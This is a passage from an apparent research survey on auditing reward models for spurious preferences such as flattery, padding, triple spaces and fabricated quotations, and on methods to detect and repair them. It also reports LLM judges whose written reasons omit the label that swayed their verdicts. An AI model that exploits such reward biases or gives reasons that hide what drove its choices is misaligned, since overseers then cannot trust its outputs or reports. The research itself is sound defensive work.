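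They tested the method on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Based on this single rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. As they added typos to more of the words, the average effect estimated from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the average from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

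Reber and colleagues also applied double rewriting to several real reward models that ranked highly on the benchmark RewardBench. It gave much smaller length effects than a simple comparison of average scores for long and short responses did. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons of averages. Length and score can still correlate strongly, because long responses may score well for their content. Penalising length would then remove reward given for that content.

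One of the models was designed to fix another's supposed length bias. The improvement was smaller when measured by double rewriting than by the simple comparison, and double rewriting also showed signs that the newer model had begun to penalise complexity.

Adding a feature can have a different effect from removing it, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. The effect of adding flattery to answers that lack it is probably more useful for predicting reward hacking, since a policy would learn to make that change. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60, which makes the method cheap enough for routine use.

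### Which edits reverse a preference

Bias strength describes an average over many responses, but a developer may also want to know why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by editing both responses along 15 preset attributes, including correctness, assertiveness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first identifies the relevant words, then changes the text around them to make the preferred response worse in that respect or the other response better.

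The reward model then compares each edited response with the unedited rival. An edit that reverses the preference is called a counterfactual and suggests that the attribute mattered to the original preference. An edit that leaves the preference unchanged is called a semifactual and suggests that the attribute mattered less. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the preference.

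Jiang and colleagues compared three open reward models using 500 comparisons from each of three datasets, keeping only those in which all three models chose the same response. Two of the models, v1 and v2, appear to be the earlier and later OpenAssistant models that Revel and colleagues studied. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by how often making the preferred response worse reversed the preference. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the similarity between rankings was 0.68 for v1 and the third model, but only 0.16 for v1 and v2. The attributes to which v2 was most sensitive included harmlessness and refusing to answer. Only v2 was trained on this dataset, so the result agrees with the large rise in the harmlessness imprint that Revel and colleagues found by regression.

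In one comparison, a user asked who owned a phone number. Both v1 and v2 preferred the response that withheld private information, so both would have counted as correct on a test set of ordinary pairs. Making that response worse in any of five respects, including assertiveness and general appropriateness, reversed v1's preference. Only edits to sensitivity and informativeness reversed v2's preference, and the edit to harmlessness was among the five that lowered the response's v2 score most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2 had a more trustworthy basis for the same preference.

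The edits also exposed faults in v2. In an exchange about betting on dog fights, v2 scored a proper refusal higher when GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added incorrect information. Two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, also gave higher scores to some disrespectful versions.

Flip rates can be misleading because they depend on how far ahead the preferred response was. A response that leads by 3 points stays ahead after losing 2, while one that leads by 0.5 falls behind after losing 0.6. The size of the score change is therefore worth reporting alongside the flip rate. Sometimes there are also few flips to study. Jiang and colleagues found edits to both responses that reversed the preference in 80% of comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, but in only 33% of those from HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer. Each edit is also a single rewrite, so it can introduce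 the side changes that Reber and colleagues correct for.

### Do written reasons make these tests unnecessary?

A generative reward model writes an explanation, but this gives only a stated reason for the verdict, such as "Response B is clearer", which may not be a cause. Something is a cause if changing it would have changed the verdict. The only way to find causes is to change something and check the verdict again, as is done with a counterfactual pair.

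Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied such a test to six LLM judges. They gave each judge pairs of responses, with a label after each response stating its origin, such as 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. They then swapped the labels without changing the responses. The verdict shift is the rate at which a judge chose the first response when it was labeled 2025, minus the rate when it was labeled 1950. They also counted how often the judge's written reason mentioned the label. The results below come from 100 pairs of creative writing.

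| LLM judge | Shift towards the 2025 label, in percentage points | Reasons that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

Claude 3 Haiku's reasons gave no sign of a label that changed a large share of its verdicts. On factual questions, where a recent date could be relevant, Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and Gemma in 46%, while the other four judges never did. The date still shifted Qwen's verdicts by 32 points and Gemma's by 37.

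This experiment is limited evidence about generative reward models. Its judges are general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. Marioriyad and colleagues also asked the judges to give the verdict before the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the verdict. Many generative reward models reason first, which could make their explanations more faithful.

Reasoning first seems to make verdicts more stable. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, a 2025 comparison of judging with and without a thinking mode, tested a small Qwen model under several kinds of bias, including response order and irrelevant distractions. The thinking mode raised the model's consistency from 83–91% to 91–94%. These figures exclude length bias, which remained difficult.

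Stable verdicts still don't establish that the reasoning is faithful. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, requires that the reasoning and the answer be consistent and that altering the reasoning can change what follows. The second requirement tests whether the reasoning affects the answer, but reasoning can affect the answer and still leave out what led the model to write it. For example, a judge might write that a response is "more thorough" because it is long, and then choose that response because of what it wrote. The reasoning would have caused the verdict without revealing the influence of length.

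The written reasoning may not even affect the answer. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers improved accuracy but did not reliably make the answers depend more on the written reasoning. Training briefly on example solutions first, or adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer, could correct this. These were reasoning models, not reward models, but developers often train generative reward models similarly, by rewarding them for choosing the response that people preferred.

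Other researchers compare a model's reasons with the reasons people gave. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human explanations into separate points and measured how many of them a model's own list of reasons recovered. The best of the 19 models they tested recovered only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the human reasons.

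In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models chose the better response. o3 found that the other response exceeded the limit, while o3-mini did not check the length and gave credit for emojis and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

That example shows poor judgement, but agreement with human reasons is different from faithfulness. A model could choose a response for its length and then write exactly what a careful person would have written, while o3-mini's poor reasons could be an accurate account of its verdict. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a reason may resemble a reference explanation and still rest on unsupported claims. Its method checks whether the reasons are sound, cover the important issues and support the verdict. This helps catch bad arguments,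 but a model can also write a good argument for a choice it made for other reasons.

Newer judges also need testing. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested judges for bias towards the sentiment of a response and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would produce. The excess was 30 per 100 for GPT-4o, 38 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 31 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. People may reasonably care about tone in some of these cases, but the figures don't suggest that newer models have become insensitive to it.

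The direction of a bias can also differ between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which paired responses with expanded versions of them, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one.

Developers can test a judge that returns only a choice the same way they test a scoring model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy count 1 when the judge chooses the version with the feature, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, so an average above 0.5 means the judge favours the feature. The developer should show each pair in both orders, because many judges are sensitive to position. If a judge also gives written reasons, they can help the developer choose what to test. For instance, if the judge keeps praising thoroughness, the developer can pad some concise answers without adding information and see whether the judge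 starts to prefer them.

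## Finding signals that nobody suspected

A developer who suspects that a reward model rewards flattery can build counterfactual pairs and measure the effect. But a person or a program has to think of a signal before a test can confirm it, and hardly anyone would think of some signals. For example, putting three spaces between words raises the scores that a leading open reward model gives on several kinds of prompt.

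If a test of a named feature gives a precise estimate of bias strength close to zero, the feature has little average effect. A search that finds no spurious signals is much weaker evidence that none exist, because it may not have covered the right feature. Recall is the share of a reward model's spurious signals that an audit finds. If a model has 20 such signals and an audit reports five of them with no false alarms, recall is only 25%. The developer can't calculate recall, because nobody has the full list of signals.

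### Proposing, testing and mutating candidates

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the whole process using LLMs. They wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice and the assistant's opinion of politicians, and had an LLM turn each topic into many realistic user prompts. They searched each topic separately because a reward model may reward a feature only in some kinds of conversation. Within a topic, the search has five steps:

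1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. An LLM then sees several answers to the same prompt with their scores and lists features that go with the scores. The researchers reverse the scores for this step, so that the answers the reward model rates highest appear to be the worst. This encourages the LLM to describe faults. They don't mention reward model biases, since the LLM might then just list the well-known ones. After merging similar suggestions, they have 64 candidates.
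2. A rewriter adds each feature to existing answers. The researchers measure the reward model's bias strength and the judge's win rate, which is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version with the feature.
3. They keep the 16 candidates that best combine a high bias strength with a low win rate. The ideal candidate is one that no other candidate beats on both measures.
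4. An LLM sees how each survivor performed and writes four variations of it, which go back to step 2. After five rounds of testing, the search has tried 320 candidates and keeps about ten.
5. The researchers test these again on new prompts with three different rewriters. They then read the features that pass, merge duplicates and remove any that people would not mind.

The fifth step has to guard against features that pass by chance. If ten harmless features each have a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The researchers therefore multiply each p-value by the number of features that enter validation, so with ten features a raw p-value must be below 0.005. They chose this correction even though it discards some real biases, because they considered it more important to avoid false alarms.

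They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model described earlier as biased towards fabricated details. It produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and following a refusal with the information the user might want. For example, one rewritten answer declined to explain how to get into a sold-out concert without a ticket, then listed the mistakes that get people caught.

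Some candidates are not obviously faults. One was suggesting that users who believe a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional, in case the topic distresses them. This seems patronising when a user has only asked whether the rapper Tupac is still alive, but a frightened user might welcome it. Whether it should count as a bias depends on what the developer wants from the assistant.

### A typo that led to triple spaces

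Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found the preference for triple spaces the most surprising. It emerged from questions about politics, after one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo.

| Round | Feature | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
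| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised typos and doubled words, so neither was a bias. The search kept them anyway because its early filters let through some features with a negative bias strength. Two rounds of variations then turned a feature about spelling into one about spacing, which the reward model rewarded. Each figure comes from only 16 or 32 prompts, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may be partly noise. In a check of all 20 topics, the bias appeared in most of the topics where users want plain conversational text.

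This discovery also suggests why several rounds are useful. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so an LLM that only compared those answers would have had little reason to propose triple spaces as a signal. The researchers compared three versions of the search, each testing 320 candidates. Five rounds worked best, followed by three rounds and then a single large round. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is tentative.

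A bias this odd may do little harm in training. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a bonus of 0.41 makes the ideal policy write the triple-spaced version about 60 times as often, relative to the normal one, as the starting model did. If the starting model triple-spaced one response in a million, the ideal policy would do so in only about one in 17,000. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, but note that it is hard to predict which ones will emerge.

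Fabricated details are more worrying because language models already produce them without encouragement. On questions about events that never happened, the search identified adding a short quotation from a named official or agency as a candidate bias. For example, one answer said it could not verify whether an Elden Ring update had let PlayStation 5 and PC users play together. The rewriter added that the game's developer had "stated 'No crossplay changes.'"

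The researchers suspected that the quotations were one case of a broader pattern. They wrote a broader description, covering specific and subtly false details about the event, and tested it. This test produced the bias strength of 2.52 and the judge's win rate of 0.156 reported earlier. The search had found a real effect, but its description was too narrow. A repair aimed only at invented quotations might have missed invented dates and figures.

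### How much an empty result means

The search returned nothing for 13 of the 20 topics. To find out how much it might miss, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted biases and checked whether the search's first step proposed them. The biases involved three features that a program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used the same model as both reward model and judge, but added a fixed bonus for the feature in one role and subtracted it in the other. They also added random noise to stand in for everything else that affects a score.

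The LLM often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The researchers take this as a sign that the LLM doesn't strictly look for features that separate high scores from low ones. It may instead list whatever stands out in the answers. That would help it find familiar features such as lists, but the result is weak evidence that it can find unfamiliar ones.

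How often the feature occurred mattered more. The LLM was most likely to propose it when a fair share of the answers had it and a fair share didn't. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If the LLM sees eight answers to a prompt and each has the feature with probability p, the chance that it sees at least one answer with the feature and one without is

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8.

This probability is 99% when p is 0.5, but 34% when p is 0.05 and 8% when p is 0.01. The LLM receives many prompts, which improves the odds, but a feature that no sampled answer contains can only enter through a later variation.

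These tests used ten trials per condition, so the estimates are rough. If the LLM had proposed a feature in nine of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 60% to 98%. The tests also covered only the first step. If that step proposed 80% of the biases and the later steps kept 70% of those, overall recall would be 56%.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy conclude that they have probably not missed any obvious and pervasive biases, though there are likely others. The planted features were obvious, so the experiment supports little beyond that claim. A harder test would be to train an unusual bias into a reward model, as Zhang and colleagues did with a few hundred formatted pairs, and then have someone who doesn't know what the bias is run the entire search.

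### Training a model to explain scores

An evolutionary search has to start again for each topic and each reward model. He and colleagues use the results of such tests to train a language model called RewardExplainer. Given a prompt and a new pair of responses, it lists in one step features that might explain why a particular reward model scored one response higher.

He and colleagues first train the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. The explainer then generates several explanations for each of 4,000 response pairs, and a rewriter tests each explanation by editing both responses. If the explanation is "uses numbered steps", the rewriter adds numbered steps to the lower-scoring response and removes them from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the steps raises the first response's score and removing them lowers the second's. Finally, they use direct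 preference optimisation to train the explainer to favour passing explanations over an equal number of failing ones.

In the test, the explainer, a version of Qwen with 4 billion parameters, wrote three explanations for each of 300 new response pairs. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed when the reward model was FsfairX, an open model based on Llama 3.

| Source of the explanations | Adding the feature raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Both |
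|---|---|---|---|
| The preset attributes of Jiang and colleagues | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| RewardExplainer, imitation only | 45.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 |
| RewardExplainer, fully trained | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |

The feedback from the reward model clearly helped, since imitation alone did not bring the explainer up to GPT-4o's level. But 51.6% of the fully trained explainer's explanations still failed. On two other reward models, the best versions' explanations passed both tests 41.4% and 45.3% of the time. A developer should therefore treat each explanation as a hypothesis and run the test on it.

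An explanation can accurately describe how two responses differ without identifying why the reward model scored one higher. He and colleagues also showed an LLM one explanation and both responses, and asked which response should score higher if only that explanation counted. In 91.6% of cases, the LLM picked the response that the reward model had scored higher. So most of the explanations described something the higher-scoring response had more of, but barely half of them passed when the rewriter changed that feature.

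Passing is also fairly easy, because even a small change in the right direction counts. When one user asked why waves are always on land, the proposed explanation was that the better response invited the user to say which type of wave they meant. Removing the invitation lowered that response's score by only 0.31, while adding one to the other response raised its score by 2.47. However, the rewriter had replaced an irrelevant question, "Are there water waves on the moon?", with the invitation, and much of the increase may have come from removing that question.

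### From explanations to a repair

An explanation can pass both tests and still describe a desirable preference. He and colleagues summarised explanations from 100 response pairs into 15 recurring preferences of another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. These included answering directly and correcting false assumptions in the question, which most people would want.

To find biases, they kept only explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results. From 50 pairs, this produced six suspected biases in RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, assertive phrasing and quoting a precise level of uncertainty. To illustrate the last, they took the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy" and added that the result was 80–90% certain to stay close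 to 70%, although nothing in the question supported the 80–90% figure.

They used these features to build training data. GPT-4o added one suspected bias to the rejected response of an existing preference pair and left the preferred response unchanged. A separate call to GPT-4o checked that the feature was present only in the rejected response and that the preferred response was still better. For FsfairX, this left 811 pairs, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs to train the reward model further. The control model was trained on the same total amount of data, all of it ordinary. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, a benchmark that tests reward models for errors associated with reward hacking.

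| Reward model | Original | Control, ordinary data only | Half targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

FsfairX's score rose by 7.6 points, but the control shows that ordinary data alone accounts for 4.6 of them, and the targeted pairs for 3.1. For the Skywork model, the targeted pairs added only 0.4 points. On JudgeBench, which measures general judging ability, FsfairX improved slightly, while the other two models lost about a point or less.

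The sycophancy scores are stronger evidence for targeted data. Ordinary preference data lowered all three models' scores in this category, with RM-Mistral-7B dropping from 77.6 to 72.4. With the targeted pairs, FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B scored above their original levels, and the Skywork model recovered part of its loss. These results fit the earlier argument that more labels from the same kind of source can strengthen a spurious signal.

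The feature appears only in the rejected response of each targeted pair, so a reward model trained on enough of these pairs could overcorrect and learn to penalise assertive phrasing even where the facts justify it. He and colleagues tested the repaired models only on benchmarks, so their results don't show how a policy trained on the new scores would behave.

### Scoring every possible word

The token scoring that Christian, Thompson and colleagues used to compare Llama and Gemma reward models began as an audit method. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It used the same question about the greatest thing ever and scored about 128,000 tokens for each model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one based on Gemma. The scan covers every possible one-token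 answer to this prompt, so it can find signals that nobody suspected beforehand.

A person still has to read the list and notice what is wrong with it. One Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but it also scored "homosexuals" near the bottom at −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. The reward model would then have learned to penalise the word instead of the abuse around it. Developers who only looked at ordinary preference pairs might miss this, because such words rarely determine which response is better.

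The scan also suggested broader biases. Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst. Common words scored higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models on the original prompt. But positive words are more common in English, and once Christian and colleagues accounted for sentiment, the effect was significant in only five. When they asked for the worst thing ever, it was significant in eight.

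The method can't detect flattery, padding or any other feature that needs more than one token. Covering every two-token answer would require about 16 billion scores for a Llama-based model. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimiser to search for sequences with extreme scores, which could miss some of them.

### Letting the reward model guide the search

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) also uses the scores to guide the search, but it looks for complete responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Its method, REFORM, builds each response one token at a time. To find good responses that score too low, it uses a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it chooses among the policy's five most likely next tokens by how much each lowers the score, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses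 that score too high, it uses a policy trained on reversed labels and looks for tokens that raise the score.

A rewrite counts as a failure if the rewritten preferred response scores below the original rejected one, or if the rewritten rejected response scores above the original preferred one. Considering ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more bad responses with high scores but made the text less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five to avoid training on meaningless text.

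They then added the failures to the training data with the correct labels. This increased the HH-RLHF training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. They tested the new reward model on responses that an LLM had altered by padding them, misspelling words, or repeating or capitalising harmful words. On average, these changes reduced its ranking accuracy less than an ordinary reward model's, though it did slightly worse with capitalisation. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second dataset, BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance.

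To get these results, they retrained the reward model from scratch on the combined data. When they fine-tuned the existing model on the failures alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, little better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's hidden states raised this only to 52.3%.

REFORM finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge. Someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. Some of them may also not be failures. In one case, a user asked what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The original rejected response suggested cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules, despite a possible allergic reaction, and scored 0.73. REFORM produced a rambling refusal full of misspellings that scored −3.56, and treated it as a preferred response with too low a score. The refusal is less harmful, which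 is what the study's LLM evaluators checked, but many people would probably not consider it the better answer.

### Errors that the judge shares

The main objection to automated search is that an LLM judge replaces the people whose preferences the reward model should represent. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search reports a feature only if the reward model favours it and the judge does not. Suppose people would choose the flattering version of a response in 20% of pairs, but the judge chooses it in 60%. The search would then discard flattery, however strongly the reward model rewards it. Testing more pairs would only give a more precise estimate of the judge's 60%.

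Reward models and judges are likely to share errors because both usually start as language models trained on much the same text, and some preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, take their labels from a language model. As the previous section described, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer of two versions of a response. A search that used either as its judge could easily overlook a reward model's bias towards padding.

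Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is sufficiently capable and aligned. To support this, they include sample pairs so that readers can check that the reported features are undesirable. The samples address false alarms well, but they don't address missed biases, because readers can't see the features that the search discarded based on the judge's output.

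Some evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had one LLM inspect another's reasoning before giving the final judgement. Across nine models and four kinds of bias, a model's own resistance to a bias did not predict how well it corrected that bias in another model. Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant to several of the biases but did poorly when auditing a Qwen model's reasoning. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the biases, and GLM-5 was the best for sycophancy. These experiments concerned LLM judges answering factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. Still, they suggest that a developer should not choose one generally strong judge and rely on it for every kind of bias.

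Using judges from several companies would help with errors that only some of the judges make, but developers need people to catch the errors that all of them make. One affordable check would be to show people 30 counterfactual pairs for each of the ten discarded features with the highest bias strength, for a total of 300 comparisons. If people choose the version with a feature only 20% of the time, the standard error with 30 pairs is about 7 percentage points, so the measured rate would usually be well below 50%.

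People play a part in all these methods. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy chose the topics, removed acceptable features by hand and recognised that invented quotations belonged to a broader pattern. Christian and colleagues compared their rankings with 1.8 million choices that visitors to a public website made between people, things and ideas. Pathmanathan and Huang relied on automatic labels because of the cost, but note that developers could ask people to label the failures REFORM finds.

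He and colleagues depend on people most directly, because they look for biases only where the reward model contradicts a human label. This protects them from errors that the reward model shares with an LLM, but not from errors it learned from its raters. If flattery swayed the raters, the reward model's preferences match their labels on the pairs that would reveal the bias, so the filter excludes those pairs. Developers would again have to ask people directly whether flattery should count.

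## Human feedback that identifies the feature at fault

In the example of 100 pairs, the better answer was always both correct and longer, so the labels fixed only the sum of the two weights. Suppose a developer now adds ten pairs that each set a short correct answer against a long wrong one, and raters choose the correct answer nine times. The score gap in these pairs is w_c − w_l, and their loss is lowest when σ(w_c − w_l) = 0.9. Together with the original pairs, this gives two equations:

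w_c + w_l = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

w_c − w_l = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

The solution is w_c ≈ 2.57 and w_l ≈ 0.37. A thousand more pairs of the original kind could not have determined this split.

Ten pairs are enough to reject some reward functions, but not to measure the length bonus precisely. If the true reward depended only on length, raters would choose the short correct answer only 5% of the time, and nine or more such choices out of ten would be almost impossible. If length and correctness had equal weight, the chance of nine or more would be about 1%. But even if length had no weight, raters would choose the correct answer nine times or fewer in 40% of such experiments. The standard error of the length weight, w_l, is about 0.57, and halving it would take about a hundred conflicting pairs. The extra precision matters because policy training can amplify even a small bonus.

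The raters in this example still only said which answer was better, and the new information came from the developer's choice of pairs. People can also say which feature should or should not count. The table shows several kinds of feedback applied to the same example.

| Kind of feedback | What a person does | What the reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting comparison | Chooses between a short correct answer and a long wrong one | The difference between the two weights |
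| Tie | Judges a plain answer and a padded copy equally good | The weight on length should be zero |
| Edit | Cuts the padding and says whether the answer improved | The weight on length, including its sign |
| Feature label | Says which answer is better on correctness alone | The weight on correctness |
| Stated reason | Writes "because it is correct" | Correctness should explain the choice |
| Comparison aimed at errors | Compares answers that the current reward favours with ordinary ones | Where the current reward is too high |

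### Ties and edits

A conflicting comparison shows how raters trade length against correctness. To find out whether padding should count at all, a developer can show two answers that differ only in padding, so that the score gap is w_l alone. If people consider them equally good, the pair is a tie. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, train on a tie as if each response had won half the time:

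loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where m is the score gap. The loss is 0.69 when m is zero and rises whichever response is ahead. Adding such ties to the 100 pairs would bring w_l to 0 and w_c to 2.94, because the original pairs constrain only the sum.

Ties with larger score gaps have more effect on the model. For a gap of m points, the slope of this loss has magnitude ½ tanh(m / 2), which is 0.48 for a gap of 4 points, 0.23 for a gap of 1 and zero for no gap. A model that already scores both versions equally therefore learns nothing from the tie. Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest gaps, which they can find just by scoring the candidates. Under a simplified statistical model, they prove that no other method that uses only the gaps removes more reliance on spurious features on average, at least for small amounts of added training. In their experiments, which included language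 models, selected ties reduced this reliance about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

These experiments used direct preference optimisation, so the reward was implicit in the policy. The researchers created ties by using a known transformation to change the spurious features of a preferred response. They assumed that the quality stayed the same and did not have people judge the ties. The human contribution was the decision that those features should not count. If the transformation also removed something useful, the tie would teach the model to ignore it.

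A person can make a pair of answers that differ in one feature by hand, for instance by cutting the flattery from an answer and leaving the rest alone. Judging the two versions equally good pushes the weight on flattery towards zero, while preferring the edited version makes it negative. If raters choose the edited version nine times out of ten, the fitted weight is −2.20. That weight may be right for invented quotations, which people actively dislike, but it would be an overcorrection for length, because many users need a long answer.

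*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the preferences of models and people on pairs such as a concise answer and the same answer lengthened with redundant phrases. Developers can use human votes on these pairs for both training and testing, provided they keep some pairs out of training to check the repaired model.

### From debugging classifiers to correcting rewards

Researchers first asked people to correct a model's reasons in text classifiers, which are simpler than reward models. In explanation-based debugging, a program shows which words led to a prediction, a person marks the words that should not have mattered, and further training reduces their influence. The method dates to at least 2009.

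A recent example is the open-source tool XMD. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *XMD*, illustrate it with a hate speech classifier that had learned to treat the word "muslims" as a sign of hate. It therefore also flagged a harmless sentence about the difference between Muslims and terrorists. The tool computes an importance score φ(w) for each word w from the model's gradients and highlights the most important words. If the user clicks "remove" on a word, its target score t(w) becomes 0, and if the user clicks "add", it becomes 1. The tool then retrains the classifier on

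L = L_task + L_explanation,

where the first term is the usual classification loss and the second measures the distance between φ(w) and t(w). A user can correct a word in one sentence or in every sentence that contains it.

Lee and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on one set of film reviews and tested it on reviews from other sources. With one version of the explanation loss, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.0% on other film reviews, from 89.0% to 94.4% on restaurant reviews and from 89.1% to 92.3% on product reviews. Results for hate speech were mixed. On one dataset, accuracy was 64.5% before the correction and between 59.3% and 67.9% after it, depending on the settings. For both tasks, the researchers simulated the clicks, using existing human annotations for sentiment and a list of group names for hate speech.

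A reward model outputs a score without an explanation that a person could correct. A developer could use the model's gradients to estimate how much each word affects the score, but this would help only with some spurious signals. A rater could click on a word such as "muslims" to flag it, but length does not belong to any single word, and an invented quotation may consist entirely of ordinary words.

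Something else therefore has to replace the explanation. A developer could use the result of an audit, for example by telling raters that fabricated details raise the score and asking whether such details should. The developer could also ask raters to explain their own choices, then compare the reward with what they say they value during training. A third option is to train a policy on the reward and show people how it behaves.

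### Preferences about single features

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to explain their choices in a simple task about picking mushrooms. As well as an overall choice, the researchers asked them which mushroom had the better colour, which had the better smell, and so on. They assumed that the total reward is a weighted sum of rewards for the individual features, and trained on

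L = (1 − β) · L_comparison + β · L_features.

Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses, the first on total scores and the second on the scores of single features. β balances them, and 0.5 worked best. In the 100-pair example, people's answers about correctness alone would determine w_c, and the length weight would follow from the sum.

The method also uses what people leave out of their explanations. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour, the method treats the other features as irrelevant, swaps their values between the two mushrooms, and keeps the label. Suppose the mushrooms are ⟨0, 1⟩ and ⟨10, 2⟩, where the first number is poison content, and a person prefers the first mushroom because it has less poison. Swapping the second feature gives ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨10, 1⟩, with the first still preferred. If one of six features decides the choice and the other five all differ, the possible swaps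 give 31 new pairs.

If every rater of the 100 pairs mentions only correctness, this procedure swaps the lengths in each pair, which creates the missing comparisons between short correct answers and long wrong ones. The labels still favour the correct answer 95 times, so w_c − w_l is 2.94, the same as w_c + w_l, and w_l is zero. This assumes that the raters left out length because it did not matter to them, rather than because they failed to notice its influence.

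In simulations, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than plain preference learning did. The advantage was largest when only one of the six mushroom features affected the reward. Peng and colleagues also tested it on a flight-booking task with 20 reward functions and descriptions that people wrote. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. The method again learned faster than plain preference learning, even though some of the descriptions were vague or badly phrased.

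None of these experiments trained a reward model for a language model. The researchers used small linear models whose inputs were already separate features, so they could swap the weight of two mushrooms without changing anything else. They acknowledge that changing a single feature would be harder in text, for example with toxicity. A language model could rewrite the responses, but its rewrites would bring back the unintended changes that double rewriting is meant to remove.

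### Stated reasons as directions

*ReCouPLe* uses free-form reasons without needing a list of features. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues introduced it in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) and tested it on simulated robots. A neural network turns each stretch of robot behaviour into a vector h, and a fixed language model turns the task description into a vector t. The reward is h · t. The same language model turns the reason for a preference, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector v.

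The method splits h into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

h_reason = (h · v / ‖v‖²) v, and h_rest = h − h_reason.

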